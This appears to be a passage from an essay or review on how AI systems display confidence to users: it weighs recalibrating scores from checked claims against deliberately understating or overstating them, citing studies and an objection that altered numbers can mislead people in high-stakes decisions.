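A developer with a few hundred checked claims could avoid much of this by correcting the score instead of warning people about it. If answers marked 95% are right 80% of the time, the screen can show 80%. Correcting the score keeps whatever information it contained, but requires the same kind of testing as the first policy.

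Some researchers would deliberately change the number. Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable, because people regard following bad advice as worse than missing good advice. That may be right for drug doses, but in the city-photo experiment understating confidence reduced people's accuracy about as much as overstating it. Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose work Fregosi and colleagues discuss, found that overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues object that in high-stakes decisions people may follow a confident mistake without realising that anyone has altered the number.
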